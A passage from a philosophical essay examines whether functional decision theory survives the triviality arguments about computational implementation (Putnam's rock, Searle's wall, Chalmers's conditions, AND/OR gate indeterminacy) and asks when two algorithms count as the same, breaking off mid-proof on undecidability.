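The proof requires that the seven sets not overlap, or the rock could be in *a* and *b* at once. Putnam derives this from the principle that an ordinary system is never in the same complete state twice. He defends the principle by arguing that light and gravity from natural clocks keep reaching any unshielded system. Chalmers suspects that signals from several sources might sometimes cancel out, but he accepts the principle because a result limited to systems that never repeat a state would still be strong.

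Putnam also assumes that physical change is continuous, and he uses this to argue that being in state *a* causes the rock to go into state *b*. His remaining two assumptions are about implementation. He assumes that any collection of physical states can count as a single state, however little they have in common, and that a system has to match the automaton only in what it actually does.

Few critics have got far by attacking the "or", though it looks like the weak point. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, adds that legitimate physical states are also long disjunctions. For example, electrical signals in any of several components can put a desktop computer in the same computational state.

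People still use the construction. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) applies it to argue against machine consciousness, on the grounds that if running the right computation were enough for consciousness, rocks, clouds and rivers would be conscious too.

### Searle's wall

Searle draws a bigger conclusion but offers no proof. He says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. He concludes that a big enough wall is running every program, including any that a brain runs. Sprevak estimates that a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, which provide many possible patterns. He also notes that a reader could fairly ask Searle to produce the pattern. Putnam's construction is an answer to that demand.

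Searle cares more about a second claim, that a system computes only relative to an observer. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody could make one out of pigeons. A computer only needs something we can treat as 0s and 1s, and writers he quotes have suggested water pipes, trained pigeons, and an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese. He infers that the 0s and 1s are not part of the physics, so someone has to assign them. He expects that a tighter definition of computation could exclude the wall, perhaps by requiring causal relations among the program's states, but he thinks an observer would still have to treat those states as symbols.

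This is the labelling problem from MacAskill's calculators, and it seems less serious than Searle suggests. In one of his examples, a circuit uses 4 volts for one digit and 7 volts for the other. People choose which voltage stands for which digit, but not which voltage follows which. Reversing the labels renames the transitions without changing them. An FDT agent can therefore ignore the labels and use the pattern of transitions to work out whether the circuit will respond as she does. The rock is a more serious problem for her because, in that case, even the pattern seems to be up to us.

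### If everything depends on every choice

Putnam and Searle were not writing about decision theory, but their arguments bear on FDT. If a rock computes every function, it computes the agent's decision function, and so do her chair and the piece of the US economy in MacAskill's example. All of them then subjunctively depend on that function, so her graph needs an arrow from the function to each of them.

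To use an arrow, the agent must know what the system it points to would do if her function returned something else, and Putnam's account allows any answer. Suppose there is no predictor, and someone tossed a coin to decide whether to put the million in box B. FDT ought to recommend taking both boxes, because that is always worth $1,000 more. But box B is also a physical system, so on Putnam's account we can treat it as running her function. If we map a full box to "one-box" and an empty box to "two-box", one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. If we reverse the mapping, one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. She cannot see into the box and has not yet chosen, so she cannot tell which mapping fits what actually happens.

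The same problem affects the smoking lesion and XOR Blackmail, which were supposed to favour FDT. FDT reaches its verdicts in these cases by treating the lesion and the termites as independent of the agent's decision function. But both are open physical systems, so on Putnam's account they depend on that function. FDT would then have no way to tell a prediction from a mere correlation, so its defenders cannot accept the simple mapping account as it stands.

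### What the rock would have done

The simple mapping account covers only what happened between 12:00 and 12:07. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses multiplication to show what this leaves out. A system that passes once through states we can label 3 × 3 = 9 implements multiplication only if it would also have consistently given the right product for other numbers.

Chalmers based his reply to Putnam on this point. In his revised definition, a system implements an automaton without inputs if there is a mapping *f* from its physical states onto all of the automaton's states such that, for every rule $P \to Q$ of the automaton,

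$$\text{if the system is in a state } p \text{ with } f(p)=P,\ \text{this causes it to enter a state } q \text{ with } f(q)=Q.$$

The "if" must hold as a law, however the system came to be in *p*. The rock fails this test even for the transitions it actually made, because a jolt at 12:03 might have put it in a state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam's argument that *a* causes *b* avoids this problem only by holding fixed all outside influences on the rock during the next minute.

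The rock also fails to reproduce transitions that didn't occur during the run. Suppose the automaton has further states C, D and E, where C leads to D and D leads to E. Putnam's construction assigns no physical states to them, and if we assign some at random, we have no reason to expect the rock to go from one to the next. The construction matches only a *trace* of the automaton, the list of states it goes through on one run.

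Putnam objected that counterfactuals rest on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that his conditionals cover all or most situations in which the system is in the given state, whether or not they resemble the actual one. We treat the law of gravity the same way, since a force that appeared only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions would not count as a law.

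*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends only the weaker claim that every open system, over a limited time, implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. This poses little problem for FDT, because an FDT agent asks what a system would do if her function returned something else, and a trace contains just one output. A film of a simulation of her is also only a trace. It still depends on her function, but only because a camera recorded the simulation, and nothing similar connects her to a rock.

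The wording of the counterfactual condition matters, as an exchange about walls shows. Jack Copeland proposed that only "honest" mappings count, meaning at least that they are not constructed after the fact and that they make the right counterfactuals true. Scheutz (1998), in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, tried to satisfy both requirements with a wall. He treats its surface as where inputs arrive and its interior as the machine. Whatever happens at the surface during the first interval counts as the first input symbol, whichever symbol that is. Whatever state the interior is in during the next interval counts as the state that the automaton's table prescribes, and so on.

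Scheutz argues that this mapping is not made after the fact, because the recipe covers every possible input in advance. He defines the labels only for the input that arrives, so no claim about any other input can be false. He therefore calls the counterfactual requirement "vacuously satisfied".

But a requirement that a wall can satisfy vacuously is too weak, and Chalmers's version rules this out. Scheutz admits that the input symbols are not systematically related to the states of the wall's surface. With a different input, the wall might have done the same things under different labels. He is right that real computers also misbehave in some conditions, such as a strong magnetic field, so the requirement has to allow for exceptional circumstances. He thinks the wall shows that we need a better theory of implementation, not that Searle was right.

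### Clocks, dials and a lump of clay

Chalmers's condition is very restrictive for a system with few states. A device that has only three states and cycles through all of them can implement just 2 of the 27 possible three-state automata without inputs, because relabelling a cycle always gives another cycle. But ordinary objects have many more states than they need to implement such an automaton, and Chalmers then found a way to use the extra states to get round his own condition.

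Suppose a system contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a long series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. We write [*i*, *j*] for the state in which the clock is at *i* and the dial at *j*. Suppose also that in some automaton, states A and B lead to each other, and so do C and D. With the dial at 1, we map [1, 1] to A, [2, 1] to B, [3, 1] to A, and so on. This leaves out C and D, so with the dial at 2, we map [1, 2] to C, [2, 2] to D, [3, 2] to C, and so on.

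Every conditional is now true. From any A-state, the system would go on to a B-state, and if someone had set the dial to 2, it would have gone through CDCD. If the clock never runs out, a system with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton without inputs. Most objects probably contain both already, and Sprevak remarks that if a rock did not, we could put a wristwatch inside it.

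Chalmers argues that this result depends on using automata without inputs. Such an automaton can only go through a fixed sequence of states until it starts to repeat, which a wind-up toy can also do. When an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on them, so a clock that advances the same way whatever the input does not implement it. Putnam had already conceded that a rock does not implement every automaton with inputs and outputs. He claimed only that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them.

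This more limited claim is nearly true. The system needs only a dial and an *input memory*, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. For example, one machine outputs zero whatever it receives, and another works out whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If we give the first machine a dial, and a tape recorder as its input memory, it also implements the second machine's algorithm.

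This is a problem for anyone who thinks a mind depends on inner computation, because outward behaviour and a recorder would then be almost enough for a mind. It seems to help FDT, whose official definition doesn't refer to what goes on inside a system.

But FDT then needs a rule for what counts as an input or an output. Sprevak considers a strict rule that requires particular physical kinds, such as button presses and written numerals for a calculator. FDT cannot use such a rule, because the agent sees boxes and reaches out a hand, while the predictor's simulation of her receives electrical signals and returns a line of text.

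If any physical event will do, however, almost anything that keeps a mark can meet the counterfactual condition. We can let pressing a lump of clay in ten different places stand for ten decision problems. Each press leaves a different dent, and we can sort the dents into "first option" and "second option" however we like, so the clay can implement any of the 1,024 possible functions. The counterfactuals all hold. If we had pressed the fourth place, for example, we would have got the fourth dent, which we have already put in the right group. The counterfactual condition alone therefore does not exclude the clay from an FDT agent's graph.

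### Separate parts

Chalmers therefore added a condition on a system's internal structure. The state of a *combinatorial-state automaton* is a list of components, such as [on, off, on], and its rules determine each component's next value from the components' current values and any inputs. To implement one, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions must change as the rules specify from every combination of values.

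Combinatorial-state automata can't compute anything that finite-state automata can't, but they leave less freedom to whoever constructs the mapping. Suppose a system has ten components with two values each, and so 1,024 overall states. If we treat it as an ordinary finite-state automaton, we can choose a separate group of physical states for each of the 1,024. In the combinatorial version, we make only 20 choices, two for the physical region matched to each component, and all 1,024 combinations then have to behave correctly. Putnam could repair a wrong transition by adding another "or" to the definition of a state. In the combinatorial version, changing what counts as "on" in one region affects all 512 combinations in which that region is on.

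Cheating is still possible in principle, but each region would have to record the whole previous state of every region, along with the input. With three components, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times their original length. A system that matched a brain this way would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. Chalmers finds even the logical possibility troubling. He suspects the account needs a further clause, perhaps requiring a single uniform mechanism to underlie each transition, but he is confident that no physically possible object satisfies the account by cheating.

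Sprevak thinks requiring distinct regions is both too strict and too weak. It is too strict because a machine can keep separate values in the same place, for example as radio signals at different frequencies or as successive pulses in a tube of mercury. Chalmers concedes a similar case, in which a computer moves data around its memory as it runs.

To show that the requirement is also too weak, Sprevak divides an object into regions that share borders. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any automaton we like, and we can treat whatever happens at the borders as signals between regions. The whole object then seems to go through the right series of combined states. This shows that distinct regions are not enough without the counterfactual condition. Sprevak says that adding the condition back is not hard, but he does not show how, and it looks hard. A region that follows its own clock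 does not respond to its neighbours, and one that records enough about them for us to label every combination correctly leads to the explosion that Chalmers describes. Storing the records in ever finer physical detail might save space, but the slightest disturbance would then erase them and make the region's transitions unreliable.

Sprevak also objects, more importantly for FDT, that translating a computer into a combinatorial-state automaton may not preserve the method it uses. Chalmers says that any kind of computer can be translated this way. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, keeps its data on a tape and its instructions in a separate head, which must pass every square in between to get from square 1 to square 15,000. In the translation, head and tape become entries in one long list, and any entry can affect any other in a single step. A system could therefore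 meet the conditions for the translated automaton without working as a Turing machine does. So even if a brain meets Chalmers's conditions for having a certain causal structure, that might not settle which algorithm it is running.

FDT could exclude the clay by requiring a twin to share the agent's internal organisation, but this may also exclude the predictor who takes shortcuts.

### Where the computing gets done

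Complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems take, suggests a way to exclude the clay without looking inside it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) discusses a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. With enough states to choose from, we can always label the waterfall's initial states as chess positions and its final states as good moves. But to use the waterfall in a game, we would need a procedure for turning a position into an initial state and a final state back into a move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem by itself, so the waterfall would contribute nothing essential.

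*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) argues that anyone who claims the waterfall and the chess program are equivalent should have to demonstrate it using methods too weak to solve chess problems on their own. Copeland had already made a similar point about Searle's wall. To construct the mapping, someone has to record what a real computer does while it runs WordStar and then attach the record to the wall, so all the computing happens in the real computer.

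This reply suits FDT particularly well. Suppose, as far as we can make sense of it, that the agent's function had returned "two-box" instead of "one-box". The clay would still have the same dent in the same place, but we would have to put the dent in the other group. The function's output affects only the mapping, so the agent has no reason to draw an arrow from the function to the clay. If a simulation is running her program, however, a different output would change the printout, and the predictor could read it the same way as before.

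Some decoding is always necessary, even if it is only translating "one-box" from French, and the complexity reply doesn't establish how much is too much. Complexity theorists mostly study how the amount of computation grows as problems get larger. The key to the ten dents would fit on an index card and takes no effort to use, so the amount of computation alone doesn't rule it out. One could make the idea a matter of degree by giving less weight to mappings that take longer to describe. Aaronson's claim about the waterfall is also a conjecture, though a very plausible one.

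*Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) combines several of these demands. It denies that a thrown rock computes its own trajectory. A system computes something only if it has an organised way of taking in and giving out information, the grouping of its physical states is robust, and its transitions match those of the abstract process. Otherwise the observer is projecting the computation onto the system. A predictor's computer would easily meet these conditions.

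### Can FDT let the bucket compute?

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, keeps the simple mapping account as it is. He accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever computation underlies human thought. He argues that this would matter only if implementing the right computation were enough to have a mind, which he denies. He sees computation as a mathematical tool that scientists use to explain what brains do. On his view, they should choose mappings that connect real inputs to real outputs, follow the causal path between them, and give testable predictions. A bucket of water doesn't do anything that needs a cognitive explanation.

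FDT assumes that whatever computes the agent's function depends on it, which is a version of the assumption that Schweizer rejects. To answer as he does, a defender of FDT must give this up and say that only some implementations carry subjunctive dependence. The criterion for selecting those implementations would then be all that determines which objects depend on the function, since on the liberal account every object implements it. Schweizer's scientists can select mappings by how well they explain and predict behaviour. An FDT agent cannot simply do the same, because predictive success does not distinguish subjunctive dependence from mere correlation. Under FDT, for example, she should ignore eye colour even if it predicts choices 99% of the time.

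### How many computations are left?

If a theory of computation requires lawful transitions, separate parts and a mapping that does not do the computing itself, then rocks, walls and buckets don't run algorithms, at least not ones as complicated as a person's decision-making. Such a theory is still unfinished. Sprevak complains that nobody has explained what makes two parts independent. He also thinks a theory of implementation can easily do any two of three things (be clear, avoid triviality and make no appeal to minds), but that doing all three is hard. But uncertainty about whether two radio signals count as separate parts is no reason to think that a rock runs WordStar. Step 5 of MacAskill's argument, that almost every theory of computation is too permissive, is therefore much weaker than he supposed.

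A system can still run more than one algorithm. Chalmers says that most systems implement more than one automaton. Everything implements the trivial single-state automaton, one computer can run several programs, and one program can run another. He expects a brain to implement many automata, which describe different parts of it at different levels of detail. An observer may choose which description to use, but whether each one is true of the brain is an objective matter.

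Chalmers accepts this result, and even allows that one piece of matter might support two minds. The result is a problem for FDT, though, because different true descriptions give an agent different twins. Described neuron by neuron, she may run the same automaton as an exact simulation of her brain and nothing else. Described more coarsely, she also runs the same automaton as a predictor who models only her main reasons. She two-boxes against that predictor if she uses the neural description and one-boxes if she uses the coarser one.

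Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that the theories that avoid Putnam's conclusion are still consistent with a weaker one, that the laws of nature allow a single physical system to implement different complex automata at the same time. The descriptions of the system as these automata need not be finer and coarser versions of each other.

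## Can one device run two different algorithms at once?

An ordinary electronic part can compute two different functions, without the contrived grouping of states that Putnam needed to count a rock as a computer. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a logic gate with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only if both inputs are high.

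| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means "true" | If high means "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If high means "true", the gate computes AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. If high means "false", the same gate computes OR, which is true when at least one input is true. Nothing about the gate favours either labelling. Philosophers call this *computational indeterminacy*. *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir 2026) defines it as a case in which one physical system potentially computes several functions and no fact settles which it is actually computing.

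AND and OR are *dual* functions, meaning that swapping true and false throughout one of them gives the other. Some functions, such as NOT, are their own duals, so swapping the labels leaves them unchanged. Of the 16 functions of two true-or-false inputs, 4 are their own duals. With five inputs the share falls to 1 in 65,536, so Fresco and colleagues reject the suggestion that only tiny circuits are indeterminate. Arithmetic is also affected, because a device that adds will multiply if its users treat the numbers as logarithms, as they do with a slide rule. Fresco and colleagues argue that a locust neurone that helps detect approaching objects can be described as either adding or multiplying. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) goes further and argues that we can view many physical systems as performing infinitely many computations, depending on how we decode their variables.

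These are all cases of *relabelling*, like MacAskill's two calculators. *From Maps to Metabolism* uses the AND/OR gate to argue, as Searle did, that computation depends on an observer. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies that the labels do not cause the gate to switch, which is also why an FDT agent can ignore them. This reply helps less if observers can also choose which voltages count as the same.

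### Three voltages instead of two

Shagrir describes a gate that responds differently to three ranges of voltage: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

| Input 1 ↓ / Input 2 → | low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | middle | middle |
| middle | middle | middle | middle |
| high | middle | middle | high |

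Suppose we describe this gate with only two values, 0 and 1. If we group middle with low and call both 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If we group middle with high and call both 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR. This time, low is 0 and high is 1 on both readings, and only the value we assign to the middle range changes.

Both readings meet Chalmers's causal and counterfactual conditions without the tricks used to argue that a rock computes. The inputs cause the output and arrive on separate wires. Each reading covers all nine combinations of inputs, and the gate would respond correctly to every one, including any it never receives. Each group is a single unbroken range of one physical quantity, so we do not have to join unlike states with "or".

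Shagrir then builds larger systems by adding a second kind of gate, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. This gate computes AND on either grouping. A chain of four gates that alternates between the two kinds, starting with the second, computes AND, AND, AND, AND when 1 means "above 5 volts" and AND, OR, AND, OR when 1 means "above 2.5 volts". The two computations have the same number of steps, so neither is a simplified version of the other. Even the second gate, which computes AND on both groupings, can be in two computational states at once. If both its inputs are 3 volts, it turns 0 and 0 into 0 when 1 means "above 5 volts", and 1 and 1 into 1 when 1 means "above 2.5 volts".

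Shagrir bases his conclusion about complex automata on gates like these. He thinks engineers could probably use them to build a system that runs two such automata of the same size, but he offers no general proof and does not say that brains or ordinary computers do this.

Some pairs of functions do not fit into a three-range gate. Shagrir also proposes a gate that computes XOR (true if exactly one input is true) on the first grouping and NAND (false only if both inputs are true) on the second. This cannot work, because when one input is high and the other is middle, XOR requires a high output and NAND requires a low one. A gate with four ranges avoids the conflict, because four ranges can carry two independent yes-or-no signals. But one of the two groupings then has to join ranges that are not next to each other, which makes that grouping look a little more like Putnam's "or".

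Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, show that regrouping is not just a form of relabelling. Their gate's output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. The gate computes XOR if middle counts as low and OR if middle counts as high. Relabelling can't turn XOR into OR, because swapping true and false turns XOR into its own negation and OR into AND.

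### A copy wired the other way round

To see whether this changes what FDT recommends, suppose a single two-range gate represents all of an agent's decision-making, and she plays the twin dilemma with its original payoffs. One sensor sends her gate a high voltage if the other player has the same evidence as her, and another sends a high voltage if the stakes are as described. The gate's output is high only if both inputs are high, and a high output makes her cooperate.

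Her opponent is a copy of her in which an engineer has swapped high and low voltages throughout. Its sensors send a low voltage for "yes", and a low output makes it cooperate. To behave as she does, the copy needs her gate with high and low swapped, so that the output is low only if both inputs are low.

If we label high as "true" in both machines, she computes AND and her copy computes OR, but if we switch the labels only in the copy, both compute AND. An agent who drew an arrow only between identical functions would defect on the first labelling and cooperate on the second. But she can put the wiring in her graph, just as she could with the simulation that printed the wrong word. Whenever her gate's output is high, the copy's is low, which makes the copy cooperate. Cooperating is therefore worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, whichever labels she uses.

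A physical difference in the wiring would change the advice, as it should. Suppose the engineer had copied her sensors and gate exactly and crossed only the output, so that a high voltage made the copy defect. The copy would then do the opposite of whatever she did. Cooperating would pay her nothing and defecting would pay $1,001,000, so she should defect. Relabelling the voltages would not change this either.

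### When regrouping changes the advice

Regrouping is more troublesome. Suppose that two players each have $100 and can give the other nothing, $50 or $100. The recipient gets $3 for every dollar given. Each player has a gate whose output determines how much she gives. She gives nothing if the output is low, $50 if it is in the middle, and $100 if it is high. Both gates receive the same two voltages.

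The agent has the gate from Papayannopoulos and colleagues. The other player's gate is the same, except that it outputs middle instead of low when both inputs are low, so the other player always gives something. If FDT links two players only when they compute the same function, its advice depends on how the agent groups the outputs.

| Where the middle voltage belongs | Agent's function | Other player's function | FDT's advice |
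|---|---|---|---|
| with low | XOR | XOR | give $100 |
| with high | OR | always 1 | give nothing |
| in a group of its own | three-valued | differs in one case of nine | give nothing |

If middle belongs with low, an output of 1 means giving everything. Both players compute XOR on the same inputs, so the agent treats their outputs as one. If the output is 1, both players give $100 and she ends up with $300. If it is 0, she ends up with at most $250, by keeping her $100 and receiving $150. She should therefore give everything.

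If middle is grouped with high, an output of 1 means giving something. The agent computes OR, while the other player's gate returns 1 for every input. These are different functions, so she draws no arrow between them and treats the other player's gift as fixed. Giving nothing then leaves her at least $50 better off than giving something.

The voltages, wires and payoffs are the same on both readings. Adding a known relation between the outputs was enough for the reversed copy, but it does not help here, because on the second reading the other player's output is always 1 and so does not vary with hers.

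The agent could refuse to group the voltages, since the payoffs distinguish all three amounts. But the two three-valued functions differ in one case, so by a strict standard she still has no twin and gives nothing. This seems wrong, because the other player gives $100 in exactly the same situations as she does. She could accept a match in eight of the nine cases, but she would then need a rule for how much matching is enough and which cases matter.

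The conflict arises only because giving comes in degrees. If she could give only everything or nothing, some threshold voltage would separate the two acts, and only one grouping would correctly describe what she does. The same is true of the choice between taking one box and taking two. Shagrir notes, however, that a device's effects do not always settle which grouping is correct, because a robot's arm might also move a little or a lot.

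### Four ways of choosing a reading

Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which function such a device computes. They were mostly thinking about explanation in cognitive science, but we can apply their proposals to both games.

Shagrir (2022) argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that the answer depends on what the device's states represent. His example in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* is a gate that receives signals about pressure on the left and right sides of a robot's gripping surface. The gate's output is low when both inputs are low and high otherwise. If high voltages represent pressure, a high output represents pressure on at least one side, so the gate computes OR. If low voltages represent pressure, a low output represents pressure on both sides, so it computes AND.

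This gives a sensible answer about the reversed copy, whose low voltages represent what the agent's high voltages represent. Both therefore compute AND, and the agent cooperates. In the giving game, the middle voltage presumably represents a gift of $50, which favours the three-valued reading, on which she has no exact twin.

The main objection is that philosophers disagree about what makes a physical state represent anything. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, adds that the account risks being circular if a system's computations are also supposed to help explain what its states represent. This is less of a problem for FDT than for other theories, since FDT already needs an account of representation for predictors who rely on notes or an appointment book. But if what a voltage represents also depends on interpretation, the indeterminacy returns.

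A second proposal is to consider what the device is for. Gualtiero Piccinini considers only a system's immediate surroundings, such as its sensors and muscles, and expects a computing system usually to use all the distinctions it can make. That would favour the three-valued reading. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, reply that computing systems often have capacities that a given task does not use. They would look inside the system first. If that does not settle the question, they would look at what evolution or another selection process has fitted the system to do in its wider environment.

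In one thought experiment, a plankton has two light sensors. It drifts if both sensors are dark, swims upward if both are brightly lit, and otherwise moves sideways. If evolution selected this behaviour because it helps the plankton find food near the surface, only swimming upward matters, so its visual system computes AND. If evolution selected it because it helps the plankton get away from competitors, movement in either direction matters, so the system computes OR.

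On this account, the agent and her reversed copy both have gates whose job is to produce cooperation when two conditions hold, so she cooperates. It can also settle what she does in the giving game if the gates have a suitable history. If their job is to pick out occasions for giving everything, both compute XOR and she gives $100, but if it is to pick out occasions for giving something, she gives nothing.

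But history seems to be the wrong basis for identifying algorithms in FDT. Fresco and colleagues consider a part that arises by chance and is physically identical to one that evolved. They accept that two physically identical plankton could then compute different functions. An agent's accidental duplicate, however, would respond to the twin dilemma exactly as she does, so she has as much reason to cooperate with it as with a twin that engineers built.

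Dewhurst proposes to identify a gate's computation by its physical pattern of inputs and outputs, which is the same whether the gate is read as AND or OR. He grants that a gate has no determinate logical function until someone assigns values to its voltages, but he denies that this makes its computation indeterminate. Shagrir's gate maps three ranges of input voltage to three ranges of output voltage, and a complete description of how it does so doesn't require choosing between AND and OR.

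Taken strictly, this makes the reversed copy a different computer. Its gate is the mirror image of the agent's, and Dewhurst counts mirror-image gates as distinct because we could tell them apart if they were in the same system. If FDT required the same computation in this sense, the agent would defect and get $1,000, although cooperating would have earned her $1,000,000. The problem extends beyond mirror images. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf point out that an electrical AND gate and a water-powered one would not compute the same thing either. Dewhurst admits that his argument might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent. In that case, even a very good computer simulation of a human agent would not perform the same computation as the agent.

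A milder version ignores the volts and keeps only the most detailed pattern of differences between states. Papayannopoulos and colleagues attribute such a view to Dimitri Coelho Mollo. If we may also rename the states, the agent and her reversed copy match again, so she cooperates. The players in the giving game still do not match, because their gates differ in one case.

The remaining proposal is that context determines the reading. *Computation in Context* argues that a system implements a computation only relative to a *labelling scheme*, which sorts its physical states into groups and assigns a value to each group. The paper compares this with the logician Gottlob Frege's example of a pile of playing cards, which is fifty-two if we are counting cards and one if we are counting packs. This doesn't make counting arbitrary, because the question specifies what to count. Similarly, engineers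 choose a scheme that makes a circuit useful and reliable, and neuroscientists choose one that fits what they know about the brain's structure and behaviour.

With the reversed copy, the agent wants to know whether it will cooperate if she does. That is a reason to label each machine's voltages by what they make it do, and under those labels both machines compute AND. In the giving game, one grouping is better for predicting who will give everything, and the other for predicting who will give anything at all. Both predictions are useful to her, and the context does not determine which grouping she should use when deciding what to give.

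*Computation in Context* accepts that the evidence will sometimes leave several schemes open, and that scientists may then choose one because it is conventional or easy to work with. This does little harm in science, because someone who describes the gate as computing OR can agree that it computes XOR under another scheme. But the agent has to decide whether to hand over her $100, and the familiarity of one scheme gives her no reason to do so.

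## How alike must two decision processes be to count as the same?

In the giving game, the two players' gates matched in eight cases out of nine, and it was unclear whether that made them twins, partly because we could group the voltages in more than one way. But the same question arises even when nobody disputes what either machine is running. Suppose both players in the twin dilemma are computer programs, and the agent has a complete printout of each. She still needs to know whether the programs are similar enough for her to choose as if she were choosing for both.

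She could require identical code, the same algorithm, or only the same function. These standards give different advice even in simple cases.

### Two ways to sort the messages

Suppose each player receives 64 messages about the game, sorts them by date, and then runs the same FDT program on the sorted list. The agent uses insertion sort. She takes the messages one at a time and compares each with the latest message she has already sorted, then the next latest, until she finds its place. The other player uses mergesort, which starts with 64 piles of one message each and merges pairs of piles until one sorted pile is left. To merge two piles, it repeatedly compares their earliest remaining messages and takes the earlier one.

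Insertion sort and mergesort always produce the same list, but if the messages arrive latest first, insertion sort makes 2,016 comparisons and mergesort makes 192. The table shows what an FDT agent would do against this player and three others if she drew an arrow only where the standard was met.

| Other player's program | Identical code | Same algorithm | Same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
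| Copy with an added comment | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Copy that uses mergesort | defect | unclear | cooperate |
| Program that always cooperates | defect | defect | defect, if other games count |

Requiring identical code is clearly too strict. If both players insist on it, a single comment, which is a note to human readers that the computer ignores, is enough to make them both defect, and each gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

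Requiring only that the two processes compute the same function avoids this mistake, and it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's example of two differently designed calculators. But if the function covers only this game, a program that always cooperates can count as the agent's twin, just as the alphabetical agent did in Newcomb's problem. The agent then cooperates with the program, although defecting would earn her $1,000 more.

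Requiring the same algorithm looks like a sensible compromise because it counts programs that differ only in their comments as the same and excludes the program that always cooperates. But we can't apply this requirement to the mergesort player without knowing what makes two algorithms the same.

### Why "the same algorithm" may have no single meaning

The logician Richard Shore once asked for a definition of when two programs express the same algorithm. It had to allow programs in different languages to express one algorithm, and programs for the same function to express different ones. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such definition exists. The definition would have to make sameness an *equivalence relation*, which means that every program is the same as itself, that if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A, and that if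 A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

Competent people disagree about whether particular procedures are the same algorithm. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 21 and 6, the version in most textbooks divides 21 by 6, gets a remainder of 3, finds that 3 divides 6 exactly, and returns 3. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so 21 becomes 15, 9 and then 3, and then 6 becomes 3. The textbook version takes two divisions and Euclid's takes four subtractions, yet most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. On a very simple computer that divides by repeated subtraction, the two can become the same program.

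We might try to settle such disputes by comparing the steps. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm by the records of steps that a program produces, so two differently written programs can count as one algorithm. But Blass and colleagues think our ordinary idea of an algorithm does not require the steps to match. One version of Euclid's algorithm uses the distance to the nearest multiple instead of the remainder. It can pass through entirely different numbers on the way to the answer, and people still call it Euclid's.

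The answer also depends on why someone is asking. Suppose one program converts a text and a second program analyses the result. We can store the whole converted text first, or recompute each character whenever the second program reads it. Storing is faster, but recomputing needs less memory. Someone programming a device with little memory may therefore consider these different algorithms, while someone with plenty of memory may consider them the same algorithm with a different implementation detail.

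An FDT agent's purpose is to find out whose choices depend on the function she computes. Speed and memory usually make no difference to that, but they would matter if the game had a deadline that the mergesort player could meet and she could not.

The last difficulty is that small differences add up. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small piles, using insertion sort on each pile, and then merging the piles. This is mergesort if each pile contains one paper, and insertion sort if a single pile contains them all. For our 64 messages, doubling the pile size six times turns mergesort into insertion sort.

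| Messages in each starting pile | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, if the latest come first | 192 | 192 | 224 | 320 | 544 | 1,024 | 2,016 |

Many people would say that doubling the piles doesn't change the algorithm, but that insertion sort and mergesort are different algorithms. No equivalence relation allows both judgments, because repeated doubling turns one sort into the other. If seven FDT players each used one of these versions, the agent would have to cooperate with all of them or find the point in the row where the algorithm stops being the same.

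In this example she should cooperate with all seven, because the sorting never affects the choice. Blass and colleagues' argument is therefore less damaging to FDT than it may seem. It counts against using "the same algorithm" as an all-or-nothing test, but FDT could use a standard tied to its own purpose, or let dependence come in degrees.

### Can anyone check that two programs compute the same function?

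Whether two programs agree on every input is at least a precise question, but no program can compute the correct answer for every pair. To see why, suppose we had such a checker and wanted to know whether some program *P* ever stops running.

1. We write a program *Q* that takes a number *n*, runs *P* for *n* steps, and returns 1 if *P* has stopped by then and 0 if it has not.
2. We write another program, *Z*, that always returns 0.
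3. We ask the checker whether *Q* and *Z* compute the same function. They do if and only if *P* never stops.

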